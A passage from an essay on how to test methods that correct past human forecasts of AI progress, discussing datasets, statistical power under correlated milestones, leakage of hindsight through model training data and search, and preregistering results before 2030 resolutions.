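- one that copies forecasts shifted by the errors measured so far
- one that learns only from outcomes
- one that sees forecasts as evidence and learns from outcomes

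They would then score each version against later outcomes, separating AI questions from the rest and comparing average forecasts with the share of events that happened.

Much of the data already exists. The XPT has 38 resolved questions with forecasts from 2022. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes 179 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus published before June 2022 and resolved after June 2023, each with a forecast history and at least 20 forecasters. Technology is only one of the seven subjects in the larger collection they come from, so probably few of them are about AI.

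Correlation between AI milestones would limit what the test could show. With 20 independent milestones that each had a 50% chance, the share that happens has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a 30-point bias would stand out. If the milestones were so closely related that they amounted to only five independent ones, the standard error would be 22 points, and a 30-point gap between forecasts and outcomes could be due to chance.

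Keeping later information out of the test is harder. The training data of a language model released in 2026 already includes the 2025 Olympiad medal results, and models from 2022, which predate those results, were poor forecasters. Developers could train a newer design entirely on old text, but that would be expensive. Search engines can also leak later information, even when they return only old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. A fixed archive of old news, like the one behind OpenForesight, avoids part of this problem.

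A version that takes less compute could replace the language model with a simple statistical model. This model would receive only the forecast, the group that made it, the date and the subject, and learn how to adjust the forecast. This version couldn't test whether an oracle understands AI, but it could compare shifting forecasts, weighting them and using them as evidence, with almost no risk of leaks.

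Testing from a single starting date would still favor whichever method suited that period. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2023 who bets everything on one result of the 2024 US election. If the bet is right, all the forecasts that depend on the election score well. Similarly, an oracle that simply raised every AI forecast would do well on the years after 2022, when progress was fast. Repeating the test with forecasts from 2019 would help, because the AI questions that had resolved on Metaculus by July 2021 pointed slightly toward overprediction.

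Developers also know what happened from 2022 to 2026, so they could choose corrections that fit those outcomes. To prevent this, they could finalize each method now, apply it to LEAP's forecasts from 2026, and publish the results before the questions resolve in 2030.
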